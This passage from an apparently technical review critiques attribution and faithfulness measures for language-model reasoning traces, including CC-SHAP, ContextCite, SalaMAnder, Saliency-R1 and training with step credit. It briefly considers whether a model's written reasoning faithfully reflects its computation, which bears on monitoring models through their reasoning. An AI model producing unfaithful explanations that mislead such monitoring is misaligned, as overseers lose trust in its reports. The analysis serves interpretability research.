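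The scores were more spread out in more capable models. The post measured the spread with entropy, which is higher when credit is shared more evenly. Entropy was 0.796 for the oldest model, 0.967 for GPT-3.5 and 1.133 for GPT-4, equivalent to an even split among 2.2, 2.6 and 3.1 earlier numbers, respectively. These figures come from a single example.

The scaling might also produce this pattern. Suppose three earlier numbers have raw scores of 0.6, 0.2 and 0 for a weaker model, which gives an entropy of 0.56 after scaling. A stronger model might work out the blanked numbers from the surrounding words, so each scores only 0.02. After scaling, each gets a third of the credit and the entropy rises to 1.10, although the stronger model relies on the three numbers much less in total. Reporting the unscaled total next to the entropy would show this drop.

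The 68% figure also has several possible explanations. One reader suggested that the model treats a wrong number as a typo and continues with the number it expected. Another pointed out that many numbers in a trace are copies, which are very easy to restore, and proposed looking only at the results of calculations. If GPT-4 corrected copies much more often than results, the 68% would be less worrying for anyone who wants to monitor a model by reading its reasoning.

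### Whether an answer and its explanation use the same words

Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) introduced CC-SHAP in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. It compares two maps of the same prompt. One map scores each prompt token's contribution to the model's answer, and the other scores each token's contribution to the model's explanation, which may come before or after the answer.

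Let $\phi_j^t$ be the Shapley value of prompt token $j$ for output token $t$. CC-SHAP first divides it by the total size of the scores for that output token, which gives a contribution ratio between −1 and 1:

$$r_j^t = \frac{\phi_j^t}{\sum_i |\phi_i^t|}$$

It then averages the ratios over the $T$ tokens of the output:

$$c_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t} r_j^t$$

The averages for all the prompt tokens form a profile. With $C(A)$ for the answer's profile and $C(E)$ for the explanation's,

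$$\text{CC-SHAP} = 1 - \text{DIV}\big(C(A)\,\|\,C(E)\big)$$

DIV is the cosine distance, so the result is the cosine similarity of the two profiles. It is 1 if they have the same proportions, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposites.

Suppose a model reads "not very good" and answers "negative". The Shapley values of "not", "very" and "good" for that answer are 0.30, 0.05 and −0.15. Their absolute values add up to 0.5, and dividing each Shapley value by that total gives ratios of 0.6, 0.1 and −0.3. The table compares this profile with two invented explanations of two tokens each.

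| | not | very | good | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0.6 | 0.1 | −0.3 | |
| Explanation A, first token | 0.7 | 0.1 | −0.2 | |
| Explanation A, second token | 0.5 | 0.2 | −0.3 | |
| Explanation A, average | 0.6 | 0.15 | −0.25 | 0.99 |
| Explanation B, first token | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | |
| Explanation B, second token | 0.0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | |
| Explanation B, average | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | −0.20 |

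For B, the calculation is (0.06 + 0.03 − 0.18) / (0.678 × 0.678) = −0.20. Explanation B draws mostly on "good", the word that counted against the answer.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks, using 100 examples from each. Every average score fell between −0.37 and 0.35. The chat versions of LLaMA 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the base versions, but scores showed no trend with model size. GPT-2 had the highest average, on a task where its accuracy was 49% and guessing would give 50%, so a model can apparently draw on the same words for its answer and its explanation without understanding either.

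They also ran earlier tests that are said to measure faithfulness, such as inserting a word into the prompt and, if the answer changes, checking whether the explanation mentions the word. The results differed widely between tests. On one task, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%.

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that all these tests, including their own, measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness. They consider self-consistency necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient, because a model could produce its answer by one internal process and a matching explanation by another. A model may also pass a test only because nobody has found the change that would expose a contradiction.

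I would question even the "necessary" part as applied to CC-SHAP.

An explanation is a sentence, so it needs words from the prompt for grammar and for naming things, even if those words had nothing to do with the answer. This may be why Parcalabescu and Frank (2024), in *Do Vision & Language Decoders use Images and Text equally?*, found that the image contributed more to explanations than to answers in four models that take images as input. The explanations could misrepresent the answers, or describing a picture could just depend more on the image than choosing between two captions does. A task whose answer is itself a description would help to separate these possibilities.

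High scores, too, can have other causes. Both profiles may favour the same positions regardless of the text, and an explanation that restates the answer will have a profile partly like the answer's. The obvious control is to pair each answer with an explanation written for a different answer and check that the score falls.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, ran a control of this kind. They gave two copies of a model different false facts, for example that the capital of France is Berlin or London. Both copies should answer that Paris is not the capital, but for different reasons, so an explanation that is faithful to one copy is unfaithful to the other. A good measure should score the faithful explanation higher, and guessing would pick it half the time. For reasoning written before the answer, CC-SHAP scored the faithful explanation higher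 in 49% to 60% of cases on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, which used analogies, it did so in 32% of cases for one model and 94% for another, but the models often seem not to have adopted the false facts on that task. The explanations in a pair can differ by only a word or two, which makes the test hard for a measure that averages over the whole explanation.

*Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (Admoni, Amir and colleagues, 2025) compared profiles on a much larger scale, with about 428,000 explanations and two attribution methods that need less compute. The scores for right and wrong answers differed by at most 0.011. Admoni and colleagues recommend rank correlation over cosine similarity because it separates explanations of the same answer more clearly. On one dataset, rank correlation averaged 0.05 for the worst of five explanations and 0.32 for the best, while cosine similarity ranged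 only from 0.077 to 0.087.

But a noisier measure would also widen the gap between best and worst. If a question has 50 scored tokens, the rank correlations of five unrelated profiles typically span about 0.33 by chance, more than the gap of 0.27 here. Scoring the same explanation several times would show how much of the gap is noise.

### Scores piled on the final step

In *What Really Counts?*, Ferrao, Basar and colleagues (2025) mapped how each reasoning step was linked to the answer in five languages. They gave translated grade-school maths problems to a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, and forced it to write each step on its own line, followed by a phrase like "The answer is" and a number. They then scored the steps with ContextCite, using 32 random removals per response.

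In all five languages, the last step before the answer most often had the highest score. Ferrao and colleagues also fitted a line to the scores, with the first step at position 0 and the last at position 1, so a steeper slope means the scores rise more toward the end.

| Language | Accuracy | Slope, right answers | Slope, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 59.2% | 5.24 | 6.54 |
| French | 48.8% | 4.59 | 4.47 |
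| German | 37.6% | 4.98 | 5.27 |
| Chinese | 35.2% | 4.96 | 4.44 |
| Bengali | 3.6% | 9.31 | 12.73 |

Ferrao and colleagues conclude that the scores overemphasise the final step, particularly in wrong answers. The table gives little support for the claim about wrong answers. The slope is steeper for them in only three languages. One of these is Bengali, where the model solved about nine of 250 problems and wrote 1.04 steps on average. A trace with one step has no first and last step to compare, unless the fixed opening phrase counts as a step. For the other four languages, the average difference is just 0.24, and the paper gives no margin of error.

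ContextCite scores also don't add up to a fixed total, so if removing text affects wrong answers more overall, their slope will be steeper even if the final step's share is the same. Dividing each trace's scores by their total size would remove this effect. The sample is also selective because the analysis leaves out responses that broke the required format, including 46% of the English responses. Some of the excluded responses had already given the answer in the middle of the reasoning.

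A version of the model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, had much flatter slopes: 1.66 in English and 1.23 in Chinese for right answers. Ferrao and colleagues interpret this as a more holistic way of reasoning. The English traces were also longer, at about 6 steps instead of 3.5, and length alone flattens the line. If the final step of an $n$-step trace scores 1 and the others score 0, the slope is

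$$\frac{6(n-1)}{n(n+1)}$$

This is 1 for three steps and 0.71 for six. Length could therefore explain some of the drop in English, but not all of it, because the slope fell by about two-thirds. In Chinese the slope fell even further, though the traces grew only slightly. The change is probably real, but the new model may repeat its results more often, so that losing the last step matters less. Removing the last step and any earlier statement of the same result would test this.

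Ferrao and colleagues found the same rise toward the end with gradient scores from Inseq, an attribution toolkit, but used only eight problems in each of three languages. They also tested negated versions of problems. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls but does not buy the 2 cans of 3 that he buys in the original. The model got only a quarter of the negated problems right, and the last step still had the highest score. Its answers usually had a probability of almost exactly 1, so the gradients were probably tiny, and scaling them may have exaggerated minor differences.

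*The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) proposes that a model reading a finished trace relies mostly on explicit answer text, such as "the answer is 18", and less on the calculations. If so, a dark final step may show only where the model copied the answer from. The model may still have needed every calculation when it wrote the trace.

Suppose the baker's trace ends with S3, "48 − 30 = 18". The table shows what three edits would do under different explanations of why S3 is dark.

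| Edit | Only position matters | The model copies the result | The model uses the calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add "The shop then closes." after S3 | The new sentence becomes darkest | S3 stays darkest | S3 stays darkest |
| Shorten S3 to "48 − 30" | S3 stays dark | S3 becomes paler | S3 stays dark |
| Change S3 to "48 − 30 = 17" | No prediction about the answer | The answer becomes 17 | The answer stays 18 |

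To test the effect of length, one could add filler words to S1 and see whether it gets darker. None of these edits requires resampling the reasoning, so they would take very little compute.

Wei and colleagues describe suggestive signs in AttriCoT's maps that the first and last steps of a trace have special influence, and that models may refer back to the prompt in the middle and later stages. First steps often restate the problem, so one would need to compare them with restatements elsewhere in a trace before concluding that their position matters.

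### Expressions in worked examples

*SalaMAnder* (Xin, Shen and colleagues, 2025) scored mathematical expressions in the solved examples included in a prompt. The scores therefore concern the link from the prompt to the model's response, not the model's own steps.

Each expression is one player in a Shapley calculation, and the rest of the example always stays in place. The method samples subsets of every size and stores the results for reuse. Xin and colleagues define the value of a subset as the average log probability of the model's response, multiplied by 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. As written, this formula favours wrong answers, because they score 0 and a log probability is never above zero. They also call the quantity logits, which can be positive, so their code may differ from the formula.

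CoSP-0 is the number of expressions whose score, averaged over many test problems, is positive. CoSP-1 subtracts from this count the number of expressions whose average is zero or negative. The table shows how several measures correlated with accuracy, averaged over five datasets and prompts with one, two or four examples.

| Measure | LLaMA 2 | LLaMA 3 | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoSP-0 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.31 |
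| CoSP-1 | 0.37 | 0.25 | 0.29 |
| Sum of the Shapley values | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Number of expressions | 0.14 | −0.14 | −0.10 |

The correlation was negative in 8 of the 45 combinations of model, dataset and number of examples, although Xin and colleagues call it robust. Each four-example result is also based on only 13 prompts, and with so few, a correlation needs to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant.

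Length is a plausible alternative explanation for the GSM8K results. With one example in the prompt, CoSP-0 had an average correlation of 0.70, and counting the expressions gave 0.63. For LLaMA 2, both gave 0.76. On the other datasets, the count did much worse than CoSP-0, so length can't explain the whole pattern. Comparing only prompts with the same number of expressions would show how much it explains.

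The scores already take into account whether the model answered correctly, so they should be tested on new problems. Xin and colleagues ran four prompts for each of two models on the full GSM8K test set. In both models, prompts with higher CoSP-0 scores always had higher accuracy.

They also altered the highest- and lowest-scoring expressions in two prompts by deleting them, replacing them with dots or introducing errors. Accuracy was nearly always higher when they altered the low-scoring expression than the high-scoring one, which is direct evidence that the scores track something the models use. But in the example they discuss, the high-scoring expression is the final calculation, which states the answer, and the low-scoring one is a minor step near the start. Comparing expressions at the same position in different examples would show whether the scores identify useful mathematics or just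 the end of the solution.

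## Training and prompting guided by the scores

Another way to judge attribution scores is to use them, for example by training a model on the parts of a trace that a heatmap marks as important. If the model improves, that may not show that the heatmap was right about what the model relies on.

Yuan and colleagues make an argument of this kind for VTRACE. They used its scores in reinforcement learning, where a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the better ones more likely. Every token in an answer ordinarily gets the same credit, but they divided the credit according to the VTRACE scores. The average result on eight visual benchmarks rose from 63.99 to 65.27. They didn't include a run with shuffled scores for comparison, so the gain might come from unequal credit of any kind.

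### Gains from random maps

*A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA* (Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan, 2020) shows why that control matters. The paper covers two methods, HINT and SCR, that train a model to respond more to the parts of an image that people consider relevant to a question. Both had produced large gains on a test where the usual answers differ from those in training, so guessing from the question alone fails. Shrestha and colleagues repeated the training with wrong relevance maps.

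| Map used in training | HINT accuracy | SCR accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
| Regions people marked | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| The same map inverted | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random regions | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| New random regions in every pass | 48.1% | 49.2% |

The content of the map made no difference. Accuracy on the training questions fell from 84% to between 70% and 76%. Shrestha and colleagues conclude that the extra objective only stopped the model from memorising which answers usually go with which questions. Penalising the model for giving any answer, on 1% of the data, worked about as well (48.9%).

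### Training on the darkest segments

Wang and colleagues ran controls. They used integrated gradients to score how much each segment in traces for 817 maths problems influenced the correct answer. In their analysis, 30% to 40% of the segments accounted for 80% of the total attribution strength, whether the trace ended in a right or wrong answer.

The length bias in their pooling rule can't explain this concentration. If 35% of segments hold 80% of the strength, their average strength is over seven times that of the rest. The segments they selected were only about 1.7 times as long as the others, which would produce a factor of about 1.3 under the square-root rule. But uneven scores don't show that the low-scoring segments were redundant, since a segment can influence the answer through what the model wrote next.

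To choose segments for training, the researchers took the strongest ones until they had 70% of the total strength, then dropped any with a direction consistency above 0.8. They always kept the first and last segments. The model still read the whole trace during training but learned to write only the selected segments.

Wang and colleagues also checked the scores against the model's behaviour. They added the segments to the prompt one at a time, forced an answer after each, and used 32 samples to estimate the chance that it was correct. The important segments raised this chance significantly more than the others did. The researchers later used the same measure to choose the 70% threshold, which would exaggerate the difference at that threshold, but the first comparison used thresholds they had set beforehand. The scores therefore contain information about which segments help a model that must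 answer immediately, though this is a limited kind of help because forced answers favour calculations over plans.

The table shows the main controls for a model with 1.5 billion parameters. "Greedy" means the model always picks the most probable token, and "sampled" is the average over several random attempts.

| What the model learned to write | Greedy accuracy | Sampled accuracy |
|---|---|---|
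| Whole trace | 44.8% | 50.9% |
| Random segments | 45.1% | 50.8% |
| Segments written with high uncertainty (entropy) | 44.5% | 51.2% |
| Segments whose removal makes the trace less predictable (perplexity) | 44.7% | 50.2% |
| Segments that raise confidence in the right answer | 44.7% | 50.3% |
| Everything up to the first correct answer | 46.2% | 51.0% |
| Segments chosen by integrated gradients | 46.9% | 51.7% |

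The reported gain of up to 4.7% is relative; the absolute gain is 2.1 percentage points (from 44.8% to 46.9%). Responses were 18% shorter. With sampling, the gain was 0.8 points and responses were 6.5% shorter.

The sampled results are more trustworthy than the greedy ones. The greedy average gives equal weight to six benchmarks, two of which have only 30 and 40 problems. The selectively trained model solved four more problems on one of these two and four fewer on the other. When Wang and colleagues used a different list of words to divide the traces into segments, greedy accuracy rose from 46.9% to 51.5%, while sampled accuracy fell from 51.7% to 51.5%. The choice of dividing words changed the greedy result more than twice as much as the attribution scores had.

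Selective training beat training on whole traces for all four models tested, with both ways of generating answers, so it probably helps a little. The evidence that attribution is the reason is weaker. The controls cover only one model, and the lead in sampled accuracy is 0.9 points over random segments and 0.5 over entropy, with no margin of error given. The random control also used a third of the segments, which would contain about a third of the tokens, whereas the important segments contain about 45%. Random segments with the same share of tokens would be a fairer comparison.

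A simpler filter that removes only repetitions and unfinished thoughts might work as well as the attribution scores. Another language model judged 49% of the unimportant segments to be unfinished thoughts, compared with 26% of the important ones, and the unimportant segments also repeated earlier text more often. Training on the text that this filter keeps would show whether the attribution scores add anything.

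Even a clear improvement over these controls would be weak evidence of faithfulness. A single 7-billion-parameter model computed all the scores, including those for traces written by other models and used to train the 1.5-billion-parameter one. The scores therefore describe how one model responds to a text, while the benefit appears in another model that learns from it. Deleting the segments scored as unimportant from the training text, instead of leaving them in as context, lowered sampled accuracy to 49.2%, below the result for whole traces.

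The confidence row is the hardest to reconcile with the argument from usefulness. Those segments have a measured effect on the model's answer, yet training on them was no better than training on everything. Wang and colleagues explain that the measure misses segments that contribute indirectly, such as early work on understanding the problem. If they are right, a score can match the results of an intervention and still be a poor guide to training.

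### Indirect influence in a fixed text

Wang and colleagues believe that integrated gradients captures this indirect influence, but a score computed on a finished text can reflect only part of it. A small example shows which part. Let $x_1$ be the degree to which a plan is present and $x_2$ the degree to which the calculation is present, both from 0 to 1. Suppose the calculation is enough for the right answer, and the plan alone gives the model half a chance:

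$$F = x_2 + \tfrac{1}{2}x_1(1 - x_2)$$

Integrated gradients gives the plan a score of 0.25 and the calculation 0.75. The plan's score reflects how well it can substitute for missing text, and would be the same whether or not the model needed the plan to write the calculation.

The confidence check can't support the claim either, because it forces an answer before the segment can influence later reasoning. A better test would resample the trace from just before and just after a high-scoring early segment.

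### Changing the model to score a step

Li, Bai and colleagues (*Learning to Reason Efficiently with Interventional Step Credit*, 2026) object that attention and entropy describe the model's behaviour at a step but don't measure how much the answer depends on that step. They compute their own score by changing the model's parameters.

To score S2 in the baker problem, they would stop the trace after S1 and have the model answer at once. They would then take a copy of the model and make five small training updates that lower the probability of writing "4 × 12 = 48" at that point. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original on other traces. The credit for step $n$ is the resulting change in confidence in the early answer $a_n$:

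$$c_n = |\ell_0(a_n \mid h_n) - \ell_{-n}(a_n \mid h_n)|$$

Here $h_n$ is the text before the step, and $\ell_0$ and $\ell_{-n}$ are the average log probabilities per token under the original model and the altered copy.

This avoids unnatural text and prevents the model from restoring a deleted step. But the step appears in neither calculation, so the credit shows whether the model's early guess depends on whatever it uses to write the step, not whether the final answer depends on the step as written. If the model wrote 46 by mistake and copied it into S3, the score could miss that number's influence.

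Li and colleagues tested whether the credit still identifies dispensable steps. They took 50 correct traces and deleted the lowest-scoring steps first, always hiding the step that stated the answer. Accuracy generally stayed higher than when they used attention or entropy to choose which steps to delete, especially when they deleted many. They also let original and altered models continue from the same point. Suppressing high-credit steps changed many more answers than suppressing low-credit ones, while accuracy on 25 unrelated problems was similar in both cases. General damage to the model therefore probably doesn't explain the difference, though damage to closely related skills might.

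They then trained a separate model to predict which steps have high credit and used its predictions in reinforcement learning that rewards short, correct answers. The training reinforced low-credit steps less and did not penalise high-credit steps for length. The table shows averages over six maths benchmarks.

| Training | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
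| None | 69.4% | 6,557 | 54.5% | 7,754 |
| Length reward without step credit | 73.7% | 4,233 | 62.2% | 4,046 |
| Credit based on attention | 73.1% | 2,922 | 61.8% | 3,114 |
| Interventional credit | 73.9% | 2,491 | 62.9% | 3,319 |

Training with the length reward alone gives nearly all the gain in accuracy. Step credit mainly makes the responses shorter, and attention achieves much of that too. When Li and colleagues replaced the parameter changes with simple perturbations, accuracy was similar but the responses were longer. They didn't try random step labels, so the deletion test is better evidence for their score than the training results.

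### Rewarding the map

Wang and colleagues use scores only to guide training, as do Li and colleagues, whereas HINT and SCR make the model's own scores part of the training goal. *Saliency-R1* (Gong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) also trains on the scores directly. It maps how much each part of an image is estimated to contribute to a vision-language model's answer through the written reasoning. It then rewards the model for the share of the map that falls inside a box people drew around the relevant region, as well as for a correct answer and the right format.

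This share rose from 19.3% in the original 7-billion-parameter model to 30.1%. A version trained without the map reward reached 25.3%, and its accuracy on nine benchmarks averaged 1.5% lower. Twelve volunteers rated the new maps as better explanations (4.5 out of 5, compared with 3.6), but their ratings measure plausibility.

Training can improve the rewarded map without making the model rely more on the image. The map counts only the positive contributions that image patches make directly through attention, and leaves out the feed-forward layers that process the result. Training could therefore increase the contributions from inside the box while other parts of the network cancel them. Gong and colleagues validated their map with deletion tests, but they ran those tests on a 3-billion-parameter model before the training, so the results don't rule this out.

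They did, however, run one test of reliance afterwards. They added noise to the image inside or outside the box and measured how far accuracy fell. (As printed, the column labels imply that heavier noise does less harm, so this table assumes that two of them are swapped.)

| Noise | Drop for original model | Drop for Saliency-R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Light, inside the box | 10.0 points | 16.4 points |
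| Light, outside the box | 6.9 points | 8.0 points |
| Heavy, inside the box | 20.3 points | 25.5 points |
| Heavy, outside the box | 15.4 points | 15.4 points |

The trained model depends more on the relevant region, so the change isn't confined to the map. Gong and colleagues also say that it depends less on the background, but the figures don't show this. The figures also don't show that the map reward caused the change, because they compare the trained model with the original model and not with the version trained without that reward. Repeating the noise test on that version would provide the missing comparison. Training with randomly placed boxes would show whether the gain in accuracy requires the right regions.

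### Opposite uses that both help

Scores can also improve training when researchers use them in opposite ways. In *How Does Reasoning Flow?*, Dong, Li and colleagues (2026) trace attention from the question to the answer and give extra credit to the 40% of tokens that carry the most attention. These are often punctuation marks, line breaks and recurring symbols.

He, Wu and Wang (2026), in *Not All Tokens Deserve Equal Credit*, reduce credit for the tokens whose probabilities change most when the prompt changes. They kept each trace fixed and told the model that the solution was either brilliant or terrible. Of the tokens that responded clearly to both prompts, 91% to 96% changed in the same direction. Praise and condemnation should have had opposite effects if these changes showed which tokens deserved credit. The most responsive tokens included "Wait", "Therefore" and full stops, while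 numbers and operators barely changed.

Both methods outperformed training with equal credit. The results don't contradict each other, because the two scores measure different things. But one method gives ordinary punctuation more credit and the other gives it less, so it is hard to see how both gains could show that punctuation was credited correctly.

Dong and colleagues also ran a test that supports their scores better than the training gain does. They blocked attention to 20% of the tokens and let the model generate again. The answer changed in 45.9% of cases when they blocked the highest-scoring tokens, 29.5% when they blocked random tokens and 14.9% when they blocked the lowest-scoring ones.

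Some training methods are also designed to work with faulty scores. *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution* (2026) gives each token the reward for its whole step plus an adjustment based on attribution, so that errors in the scores can't dominate the training. This is sensible, but the method can succeed even if the scores are inaccurate.

Using the scores to shorten a prompt tests them more directly, provided the same model produces the scores and answers from the shortened prompt. The test measures accuracy after deleting part of the prompt, and the result is easy to compare with random deletion. It shows only which parts of the prompt are enough for a good answer, not which reasoning steps the model relied on.

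A training gain would be stronger evidence of faithfulness if it shrank as the scores became less accurate. One could train on scores from resampling, then on the same scores with increasing amounts of noise added, and compare the gains with those from training on heatmap scores. If accurate scores helped no more than noisy ones, a gain from the heatmap scores would not be evidence that the heatmap was right.
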